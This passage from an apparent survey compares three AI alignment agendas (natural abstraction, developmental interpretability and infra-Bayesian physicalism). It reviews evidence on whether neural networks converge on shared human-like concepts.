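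A network turns each input into a long list of numbers. Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs have similar lists in each, because the same position in a list can mean different things in different networks. They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each paired with its caption. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest lists in a vision network. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the closest lists in a language network. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the pair scores 0.3. The result for two networks is the average over all 1,024 pairs, using the layer from each network that gives the best agreement. Two unrelated layers would score about 0.01.

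Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a sign of major differences. They also compared 78 vision networks on photographs of places. The networks that could solve more visual tasks were more alike, while the weak ones differed in many ways.

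Their explanation is that few representations work for many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They also expect networks to favour simple solutions, and larger networks to do so more strongly. Singular learning theory only partly supports this, because a simpler solution's advantage can disappear as data accumulate.

Huh and colleagues also have a mathematical argument. They consider networks that learn to tell inputs that occur close together from inputs paired at random. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to inputs a and b is, up to a constant,

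log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If forks and knives each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm is about 3.9. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, and each identifies the event completely, the probabilities are the same for images and text. Networks of both kinds should then learn the same similarities. Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and colleagues found that agreement rose when the captions were more detailed.

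### Correcting the measures

Larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity measures rise as the lists of numbers being compared get longer, even when the numbers are random. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare. If each network has 30 layers, a researcher who reports the best pair is choosing from 900, and some will agree well by chance.

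To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images and captions no longer matched, then chose the best layers again and recomputed the score. They repeated this many times and took the 95th percentile of the results, τ, as the new zero. A real score s above τ becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes zero. For example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

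Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

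You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. For each network, they linked all 1,024 items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that each pair of trees shared. After the same correction, all 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. They then reduced the credit for a shared link when its length differed between the two networks. With a penalty that removes about 61% of the credit for a 10% mismatch, the tree score fell to 35% of its original value and the neighbour score to 39%. Stricter penalties also flattened the trend towards more agreement in more capable models.

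The tree test is less independent of the neighbour test than it seems. The shortest tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of the tree. The correlation of 0.968 between tree scores and neighbour scores across the 204 pairs is therefore unsurprising. The finding about distances seems more secure, because Gröger and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by another method.

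### Agreement on broad categories

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, so the comparison is fairly coarse. If a collection contains only a few cars, any network that recognises cars will pick the same ones. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by giving the networks far more items to choose from. With 1,024 items, a vision network and a language model scored 0.135. With 15 million, they scored 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items they looked up. In the larger collection, the vision network might find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

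Two vision networks, or two language models, agreed much more consistently as the collection grew. The score for images and text also held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. This criticism also applies to Gröger and You, since both used the original 1,024 items.

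Koepke and colleagues then tested whether captions simply leave out too much. They had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer descriptions raised the agreement between language and vision networks, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision networks. So the difference seems to come partly from how the networks arrange information, and not only from what they receive.

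The detailed results only partly fit the pattern of broad agreement and fine disagreement. Koepke and colleagues compared how networks rank pairs of images by similarity. For pairs within one category, such as two photographs of the same breed of dog, agreement between vision and language networks was 77–85% of that between vision networks. For all pairs in the collection, it was only 51–58%. But when they averaged each category into a single point, the correlation between vision and language was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision networks. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports the overall pattern. It reports much stronger agreement between the centres of clusters than inside them, and finds most of the agreement in the ten directions along which the data vary most.

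These results support natural abstraction for categories such as "dog" and "car", but less so for concepts that depend on finer distinctions. They give little reason to expect minds and networks to share all their concepts.

Philosophers raise a different problem, which is that a network's responses may not show which concept it has. Something inside a network that responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk could represent "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't settle such questions, and recommends looking at how a system uses its representations in a task. Quine's rabbit example raises the same problem, and two networks that agree perfectly might both have the wrong concept. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations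 of different kinds of data align, but finds no good reason to conclude that they are converging on an underlying reality.

### What the scores leave out

Wentworth and Lorell call the evidence that AI systems converge on common concepts "ample". They cite Huh and colleagues' work, the success of merging separate networks, and the many apparently human concepts that researchers have found inside networks. They wrote this in September 2025, before the re-tests of 2026. "Ample" now seems too strong for networks that learn from different kinds of data, though it is still reasonable for networks of the same kind.

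The theorems about natural latents guarantee that one agent's concept is a function of another's, but similarity scores don't measure this. Suppose two networks both record the make of the car in a photograph and the angle the photograph was taken from. One gives the make ten times as much weight as the angle, and the other does the reverse. A given photograph would have very different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so a score that compares neighbours would be low, even though each network's information could be computed exactly from the other's.

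Scores can also be high when one system lacks a concept that the other has. Two networks could agree about nearly every video from the SmartVault even if only one represents whether somebody has tampered with the camera. The few videos in which this matters would hardly affect the average.

A direct test would start with a known natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas. Researchers would train several networks to predict one region of the gas from another, then measure how well the temperature can be inferred from each network's internal activity. They would also need to check whether a simple formula is enough to infer it, since a network might encode the temperature in a complicated way. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a large trained network, so the evidence for natural latents in particular remains indirect.

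### Feature dictionaries

Researchers can also look for shared concepts by breaking a network's activity into parts and checking whether they get the same parts each time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a long list of features, using only a few of them for each input. Researchers work out what each feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

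If a network has one true set of features, autoencoders that start from different random weights should all find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of the same language model, using the same data in the same order. Each feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction of the layer's activity. Paulo and Belrose paired features between the two autoencoders by each direction separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and the similarity was at least 0.7 out of 1.

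The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the smaller model, and about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. So an autoencoder can miss a sensible concept that another finds.

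The overlap depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Longer training increased it, and an older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results. Previous studies of that older type had found that more than 90% of features were shared in the small model GPT-2. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger models and with longer lists of features, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to list all of a large model's concepts.

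It isn't clear that the features are basic units either. Paulo and Belrose cite *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask and others, in which a second autoencoder broke the first one's features into more specific ones. An autoencoder with more features can also replace one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for words that start with L may stop responding to "lion" once "lion" has its own feature.

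A later study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, makes the instability look less serious. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

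Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features can cover the same space in every autoencoder, even though the individual features differ. Similarly, one person could describe any location in a town by how far north and east it is, and another by how far north-east and north-west, but only the first would use north as a basic direction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder can work well without finding reproducible features.

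These experiments compare several descriptions of one network, so they don't show whether two networks, or a network and a person, share concepts. But they create a practical problem for Wentworth's plan to direct a search procedure at one of the network's own concepts, because if several sets of features describe the same activity equally well, he needs a reason to prefer one.

Developmental interpretability doesn't depend on autoencoders, but its researchers have used them to check their susceptibility clusters. Training the autoencoders from a different random start might have given a different number of matches. The town example suggests comparing clusters with whole groups of features instead of single ones.

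### Human judgements and brains

Some of the clearest agreement between networks and people concerns colour. Huh and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment showing that language models place colour words at distances close to those people perceive, with orange between red and yellow, for example. They then mapped colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs and got roughly the same layout. This supports natural abstraction, since two sources of data lead to the arrangement that people perceive. But people with colour vision wrote the training text, so the language model may have learned about human eyes as well as about light.

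Huh and colleagues also cite experiments in which networks roughly matched people's judgements of which images look alike, without being trained to imitate them. Vision networks also match activity in the visual parts of the brain to a substantial degree. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the match to the tasks that brains and networks both perform, and others to how general the representations are. There is also evidence that the training data matter a great deal.

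*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that, if brains share the representation that networks are approaching, whatever moves networks towards it should also make them more like brains. This would be a useful test, but a positive result would not show which concepts they share. A network's activity can help predict brain activity because both respond to edges, faces or the length of a sentence, even if their concepts of "person" cover different things.

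### Concepts a language model can put into words

People have words for many of their concepts, and those words may have counterparts inside a language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method for looking for them, called the Jacobian lens. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the model's internal activity. A small push in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, either immediately or later in the text. The method averages this effect over a thousand texts, so the direction reflects a general disposition to produce the word rather than the word's role in one sentence.

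The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the lens at several layers.

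Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of a concept this method captures. They recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The word directions accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variation in what was left, yet this small part largely controlled the model's answers. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials, and had no effect when the researchers held the word directions fixed.

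This supports natural abstraction because human words have internal counterparts that affect what the model does, and researchers can find and change them. But the lens can find only concepts that match an entry in the vocabulary, so it can't show how many of the model's concepts have no human counterpart. It also can't read most of a concept's representation.

A network can use a property without the lens showing it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, it chose suitable words, but "past" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the model was asked about when the story took place. Similarly, an AI system running the SmartVault might use the fact that somebody had tampered with the camera while the lens showed no sign of it.

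Gurnee and colleagues also compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. Developmental interpretability aims to explain this kind of internal change, though the lens doesn't show which training examples caused it.

### Limits of the evidence

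Networks may resemble each other because they learned from similar material. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, and the internet supplied both the images and the text. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect such overlapping data to produce agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues say that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people, which could make networks more humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

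A defender of natural abstraction can point to an older experiment that Huh and colleagues cite, in which researchers joined part of a network trained on pictures of objects to part of one trained on pictures of places. The combination still worked well. This shows that two networks can be compatible without identical training data, but people took the photographs in both collections. Satellite images and medical scans would add variety, although people also decided what those instruments should record. A more convincing test would be to train networks on measurements that people rarely look at, such as a machine's vibrations, and check whether the networks still find the variables that engineers use.

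Results from networks that learn from human text are also weak evidence about systems that go beyond it. An AI that makes discoveries in physics may need concepts that nobody has yet, and the Jacobian lens could not find these because the vocabulary would have no entries for them. Koepke and colleagues used 55 models to test whether agreement with vision networks keeps rising in newer language models. When they ranked models by reasoning and general knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued when they ranked models by how well they predict text. These results are a reason not to extend the 2024 trend into the future. They don't show that stronger models' concepts are becoming less like human ones, since the comparison was with vision networks and not with people.

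Some critics doubt that there is a single set of concepts to converge on. Even temperature depends on a choice of which details to ignore, and physicists use different concepts for atoms, fluids and galaxies. An AI whose instruments worked at an unfamiliar scale might settle on different but equally natural concepts. Wentworth could reply that the translation theorem still applies, but the theorem helps only if the AI also models what people care about at the scale that matters to them.

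Agreement about common objects is also weak evidence of agreement about values. The image experiments used photographs of objects, places and the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Two networks could group every hospital photograph the same way and still differ on whether a sedated patient had agreed to the treatment. Many moral questions depend on distinctions like this, which may not be visible in a photograph.

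Gurnee and colleagues studied concepts more closely related to values. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, so the model has something that corresponds to "honest" and influences its behaviour. But people who use the word can disagree about whether a tactful silence is honest, and the experiment doesn't show how the model would apply its concept to situations its trainers never imagined.

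### What the evidence means for each agenda

These experiments matter most for natural abstraction, because Wentworth's plan requires an AI to have a usable version of at least one suitable human concept. The results so far make that plausible for familiar concepts in systems trained on human data.

Developmental interpretability depends partly on this evidence. Its researchers can study how a network forms whether or not it resembles other networks or people, and in the experiments with parentheses they wanted to explain the differences between networks. However, they would have less work if structures found in one network also appeared in others, and people can label a structure only if it is close to something they understand. Stable features and shared categories make it more likely that structures will recur and that people will be able to label them.

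The evidence hardly affects infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its goals refer to programs, so it doesn't matter whether a network groups photographs as people do. The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture concerns shared beliefs, but only between ideal reasoners, and no existing network is known to be one. Kosoy would learn more from evidence about whether people's choices fit a reasonably simple utility function, which none of these experiments measured.

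## Whether the three approaches can be combined

The agendas address different questions, but a result from one might still provide something another lacks. In an invented example, a neural network learns to predict Conway's Game of Life. Dana cares about gliders, which move one cell diagonally every four steps, and she wants an AI system to make more of them.

### Gliders under each approach

Wentworth and Lorell would look for parts of the data that have something in common. Suppose each training example is a pair of pictures of a glider on an otherwise empty board. The second picture shows an area ten cells further along the diagonal, 40 steps later. The glider can travel along any of 16 parallel lanes and start at any of the four stages of its cycle, with all 64 combinations equally likely. Either picture alone reveals the lane and the stage, and nothing else connects the pictures. The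 lane and stage are therefore an exact natural latent of six bits. Any variable that the network uses to account for the connection must contain all six bits.

On real boards, gliders sometimes crash into things. Suppose half of the first pictures contain a glider, and one glider in ten is destroyed before the second picture. Someone who sees only the second picture then has an average uncertainty of 0.24 bits about whether the first had a glider. The theorem still guarantees that the network's variable contains at least 0.76 bits of information about whether the first picture had a glider, out of a possible one bit.

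Dana would not know where in the network to find it. A network that sees the whole board could apply the rules of the game to every cell at each step without representing gliders. The theorem would still hold, since the live cells determine where the gliders are, but somebody would have to write the function that finds the gliders.

Researchers in developmental interpretability would save copies of the network during training and measure how its components respond to different patterns. They might find a stage when the network got better at predicting moving patterns, and a cluster of inputs they could label "gliders". If nothing else in the training data moved diagonally, "small things that move diagonally" would be an equally good label. They would still need Dana to say which label she meant, and they wouldn't yet have a goal to give an AI.

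Kosoy and Appel would start with the goal they have already worked out for gliders. For each hypothesis about physics, the bridge transform would return a belief about which pieces of the game's history the universe computes. This would not help Dana read the network's internal variables. The goal could also be wrong, since a simulation on a sealed computer would satisfy it and Dana may want only gliders she can watch. Superimitation should settle which she wants by examining the program she embodies, but nobody can yet carry it out.

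Anyone who gave an AI the physicalist goal would need to know how the network makes its predictions, which is a question for interpretability. Suppose the network has learned a shortcut and moves each glider ten cells along without working out the steps in between. Then the universe may not have run those steps, so the bridge transform need not count the glider's history. If the network applies the rules cell by cell, the history does count.

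### Natural latents in a trained network

Researchers could work out the natural latents of some data and then check whether a network develops a stage or a cluster for each. Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect a stage, at least in a Bayesian learner. Suppose that tracking gliders saves six bits on every board that contains one, but raises the learning coefficient by 50. If one board in 100 has a glider, the average saving is 0.06 bits per board, or about 0.042 in the natural-logarithm units of the free energy formula. The saving outweighs the added complexity after about 11,200 boards, or about 1.7 million if only one board in 10,000 has a glider.

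A concept can be natural and still too rare for a network to learn. Proponents of natural abstraction accept that people can miss natural concepts too, as a tribe on a tropical island would have no concept of snow. But they claim that natural concepts are roughly discrete, with gaps between them, so people who do encounter snow will settle on the same concept.

Discrete concepts should produce distinct clusters, which would suit developmental interpretability. But some useful concepts, such as the bias of a coin, vary continuously.

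A natural latent doesn't have to appear suddenly either. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually. One argument for studying sudden changes is that they are the most dangerous, because people can extrapolate a network's behaviour while it changes slowly but not when it changes suddenly. That is a good reason to watch for sudden changes, but it doesn't imply that most concepts form this way.

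A bias toward simple solutions does not necessarily favour natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, but the learning coefficient reflects how precisely the weights must be set, not how much information the network carries from one layer to the next.

In the Game of Life, a network that carries less information may need more weights with precise values. A picture of 16 by 16 cells contains up to 256 bits, whereas the glider's lane and stage take only six. A network that carries all 256 bits can use the same short rule for every cell, so relatively few of its weights may need precise values. A network that tracks gliders needs extra circuitry to recognise them, and more for every other moving pattern. The bias toward simplicity could therefore favour a network with no variable for gliders. Designers might make a glider variable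 more likely by forcing the network to pass its information through a narrow channel.

When several rules fit the same data, as the counting and nesting rules did for parentheses, the theorem gives only a minimum that every successful predictor must contain. Simplicity may then determine what else the network learns.

A useful experiment would test whether naturalness matters apart from its effect on the loss. Suppose that in one data set, the second half of each example repeats a coin flip from the first half. A network that learns this lowers its loss by one bit per example, and the flip is an exact natural latent. In another data set, each example has five separate pairs of coins that match 75% of the time. Learning all five patterns lowers the loss by about 0.94 bits per example, but the pairs have no good natural latent. If naturalness matters in its own right, networks trained on the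 repeated flip should resemble each other more than networks trained on the five pairs. The comparison isn't perfect, because five patterns are harder to learn than one.

Wentworth and Lorell don't plan to combine the agendas in this way. After their 2025 paper, one of them wrote that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. They still want to understand agency first, which puts them closer to Kosoy than to Timaeus.

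### Natural latents and imprecise beliefs

The theorems about natural latents assume that the agents agree on precise probabilities. Infra-Bayesian physicalism can't use precise probabilities alone, because the bridge transform would treat nearly every program as running. Combining the theories requires extending natural latents to agents that hold a set of probability distributions.

Part of the translation theorem extends easily to sets of distributions. If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates under every distribution in the set, the original inequality applies to each distribution, so the largest errors in the set give a bound that holds for all of them.

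This also gives Alice a single translation. Suppose both parts of the world show the same fair coin flip. Under one distribution Bob's variable copies the flip, and under another it shows the opposite. Bob's variable determines the flip under both, but Alice can't translate it without knowing which distribution holds. Credal sets rule out such a variable because they also contain every average of their members. Under an equal average of the two distributions, Bob's variable carries no information about the flip, so it can't explain why the two parts match, and the mediation condition fails.

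A program's output can be a natural latent even when an agent is completely ignorant about it. Suppose the output is 0 or 1, the agent allows every probability that it is 1, and two lamps each show it correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The output mediates exactly between the lamps, because they are independent once it is known. Someone who sees one lamp has at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the output, whatever its probability. Any variable that mediates between the lamps therefore leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the output.

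Ignorance about how the lamps work is more damaging. If the agent can't rule out that the second lamp flashes at random, that lamp may carry no information about the output, and redundancy fails. So natural latents can still exist under the kind of ignorance that the bridge transform requires, provided the agent knows enough about how the output affects the world.

Mediation has no obvious equivalent for more general infra-Bayesian beliefs. It is a condition on probabilities given the value of the latent. For an ordinary distribution over two variables, one can always separate the probabilities of the first from the probabilities of the second given the first, but Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that no such theorem exists for infra-Bayesian beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell's proofs also rely heavily on their measure of error adding up across independent variables, and another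 measure might not.

Another version of natural latents, based on Solomonoff's use of program length, tolerates approximate agreement about predictions. This matters when a theory changes. The discovery that water is H₂O changed what people predicted, but most would say that the concept of water stayed the same. This version may also be easier to connect with Kosoy's work, since her measure of agency uses program length too.

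The lamp example suggests one way natural latents could help identify important computations. If the agent knows how the lamps work, the bridge transform gives a probability of at most 0.02 that the program isn't running. So if several parts of the world reliably reveal a program's output, that program is almost certainly running. People are also most likely to have words for such outputs.

But a program can run without leaving traces in several places. For example, a sealed computer might simulate someone in pain and never display the result. A search for natural latents outside the computer would miss this simulation, although it may matter a great deal. One could search among the computer's parts instead, but someone would first have to suspect that the computer was worth examining.

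Natural latents could be more useful for writing goals. Kosoy says infra-Bayesian physicalism solves ontology identification by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology, and that it then needs ways to translate other ontologies into this one. Programmers can write down the atomic physics of 1900, but not the "theory of people" that human values depend on. If people's character traits are natural latents of their behaviour, a good theory of people should contain variables that can be inferred from each of several separate parts of a person's life and that explain what those parts have in common. Programmers could use this requirement to check a proposed theory, but not to find one.

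Kosoy and Appel rejected a map from physical states to paperclips, and the same conditions wouldn't fix it. The hostile agent Mu controls its own universe, so it could store a picture of Kappa's paperclips in many places and make sure that nothing else connected those places. The picture would then be a natural latent of Mu's universe, but the map would still be wrong.

### Physicalism and the theory of deep learning

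Neural networks are relevant to Kosoy's programme for a separate reason. An agent that learns from experience needs a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world, and lets the agent find good plans in a reasonable time. Such a prior is hard to construct. A hundred objects with two possible states each have more than 10³⁰ combinations of states, so an algorithm that considers every combination separately would be far too slow.

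*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn from a prior of this kind. If so, a rigorous theory of deep learning could help Kosoy understand the prior she needs. She mentions singular learning theory as an interesting approach, but in 2023 she gave two reasons for not making deep learning theory a priority. Academic researchers already give the subject a lot of attention, and substantial breakthroughs might make AI systems much more capable. She thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on the theory if they are especially well placed and have the discipline to keep dangerous results to themselves.

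The first reason is about how Kosoy should spend her own time and doesn't justify ignoring what others discover. The second is a real disagreement about strategy. A method for choosing training data could help a company make its models more capable as well as better aligned, so researchers who share Kosoy's worry might not publish it.

One reviewer called developmental interpretability among the most interesting alignment agendas and thought that it and Kosoy's agenda might strengthen each other. The reviewer praised developmental interpretability for trying to understand deep learning directly and for balancing theory and experiment, but thought its focus on phase transitions was too narrow and saw two gaps in singular learning theory.

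One problem is the uncertain link between ideal Bayesian inference and ordinary training. The reviewer suggested extending the theory to a practical method, perhaps one that samples parameters at random and approaches the Bayesian answer over time. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the method takes, much as the learning coefficient determines how much data is needed.

Singular learning theory also applies to many kinds of model, so it doesn't explain why transformers work as well as they do. They might work well because no practical learner could do much better, or because the learning coefficient of a neural network matches a measure of simplicity that people have independent reasons to accept.

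Filling either gap would help with Kosoy's problem of limited computing power, and might also help with her measure of agency, which needs a realistic measure of complexity. The learning coefficient can be converted into bits. Specifying a network with a coefficient of 500 as precisely as a million examples justify takes roughly 500 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 10,000 bits, ignoring terms that grow more slowly. But this figure depends on the network's architecture and its data. Kosoy's measure compares the complexity of a policy with that of a goal, and a goal isn't a trained network, so one can't simply subtract one number from the other.

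The reviewer also hoped that a general theory of how learning systems generalise could help infer human values. A person's values shape her behaviour through a learning process, so a theory of that process might help separate what the smoker wants from what she has learned to do. This hope depends on brains and neural networks generalising in similar ways, which nobody has shown for values.

Kosoy's theory could help developmental interpretability in return. Researchers who hope to stop misaligned values from forming need a way to recognise a goal inside a network. Kosoy lists the accidental formation of agents as one application of the theory she wants, so they could use a practical version of her measure to identify such goals.

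### Which conflicts are real

The clearest conflict concerns how people will build advanced AI. Kosoy's guarantees would apply to a system that somebody designs to meet her definitions, but not to a powerful network of another kind that a company has already trained. Developmental interpretability studies whatever networks training produces. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether the final algorithm will resemble deep learning. The conflict could shrink if trained networks turn out to approximate the agents in Kosoy's theory, but there is currently little reason to assume that they do.

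The agendas also differ on what would justify trusting an AI, so anyone combining them would have to decide which kind of evidence is enough. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee comes from the statistics of the world and covers any system that predicts well enough. Kosoy wants a proof about a particular algorithm, and Timaeus researchers measure a particular network. If the translation theorem implied that the SmartVault's predictor must contain information about tampering, but researchers couldn't find any sign of it in the network, that wouldn't refute the theorem, because the information may be there in a form they can't read.

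The approaches conflict less over whether an AI must share human concepts, because only Wentworth's plan clearly fails if it doesn't. The plans depend on different things being true, so pursuing several is a reasonable way to spread the risk.

Many of the remaining differences arise because the approaches work at different levels. Natural latents describe structure in the data, developmental interpretability studies how that structure affects a network, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory of what goals can refer to. Kosoy compares a proof of alignment to a proof that a security protocol works. Such a proof doesn't protect users who choose their birthdays as passwords, and somebody still has to check that the real system meets its assumptions. If the system contains a neural network, developmental interpretability could help with that check, and natural latents could suggest which variables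 to look for.

This division of labour would work only if researchers could pass results from one level to the next. They would need a reliable way to find a natural latent in a network's weights and a test for agency that they can run on a real system, and they don't have either yet.

### Claims about convergence

Each agenda also includes a claim that different minds or networks will become alike in some way. Wentworth expects minds in the same environment to share concepts. Kosoy's Physicalist Agreement Conjecture is about the beliefs of two physicalists with similar priors and evidence. The founders of developmental interpretability expect networks to develop similar internal structures, and they compare this to how the organs of all mice fit together in the same way even though every mouse is unique.

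Kosoy has also conjectured that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become the same type of mind. She calls this type the "attractor submanifold", meaning a small region that other minds move towards in the space of possible minds. About a year after she and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, she described the theory as her best guess about what such minds are like.

One argument for this conjecture is that physicalists can learn from the fact that they exist, because they give more weight to hypotheses that predict it. People similarly favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains where they came from, and they use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. An agent like AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it can't learn from it in this way. An advanced mind might therefore do better as a physicalist.

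Kosoy and Appel also found a reason to expect agents to keep the view they start with. Describing the physicalist view in AIXI's terms requires including the agent's own source code, which is long if the agent is highly intelligent. Such an agent of AIXI's kind therefore starts by giving physicalism a very low probability, and would need a lot of data to change its mind. Likewise, a physicalist agent starts by giving a very low probability to the view that it has a special place in the universe, and would need a lot of data to accept it. The penalty for complexity may be different for agents with limited computing power. One could also measure complexity relative to the agent's own code, which might make the two views about equally simple for a selfish agent, but then simplicity would give the agent little reason to switch.

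None of these claims implies the others. Two agents like AIXI could share the concept of a glider and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation, and physicalist agents could agree about every program the universe runs but want opposite things. Experiments give some support to the claim that agents share concepts for broad categories, but the agreement conjecture has not been stated precisely and the attractor conjecture is so far only a guess.

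If the attractor conjecture were true, it would ease the conflict over design, since even an ordinarily trained system would eventually reason as Kosoy's theory describes. But an AI might do irreversible harm before then. The conjecture also wouldn't be enough to make an AI safe, because minds of the same type can have very different goals.

### Contact between the groups

The groups read each other's work. Kosoy thanks Wentworth and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for reviewing a draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Gietelink Oldenziel also joined Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden in writing the post that introduced developmental interpretability (Hoogland, 2023, *Developmental Interpretability*).

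Kosoy also considers Wentworth's work on selection theorems related to her own question of how agents form by accident. These theorems concern the kinds of agents that processes such as evolution and training tend to produce. In a review appended to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one reader expected useful exchange between Kosoy's programme and singular learning theory, especially about the biases of learning systems.

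These are comments, references and personal connections, not joint results. The number of researchers limits what the groups can do together. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that this field has the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time workers, more than the survey's estimate for natural abstraction. Kosoy says her agenda has more well-defined open problems than people to work on them. A joint project could start fairly easily with a network that predicts the Game of Life, because researchers can control the training data, know the rules exactly and agree on what a glider is.
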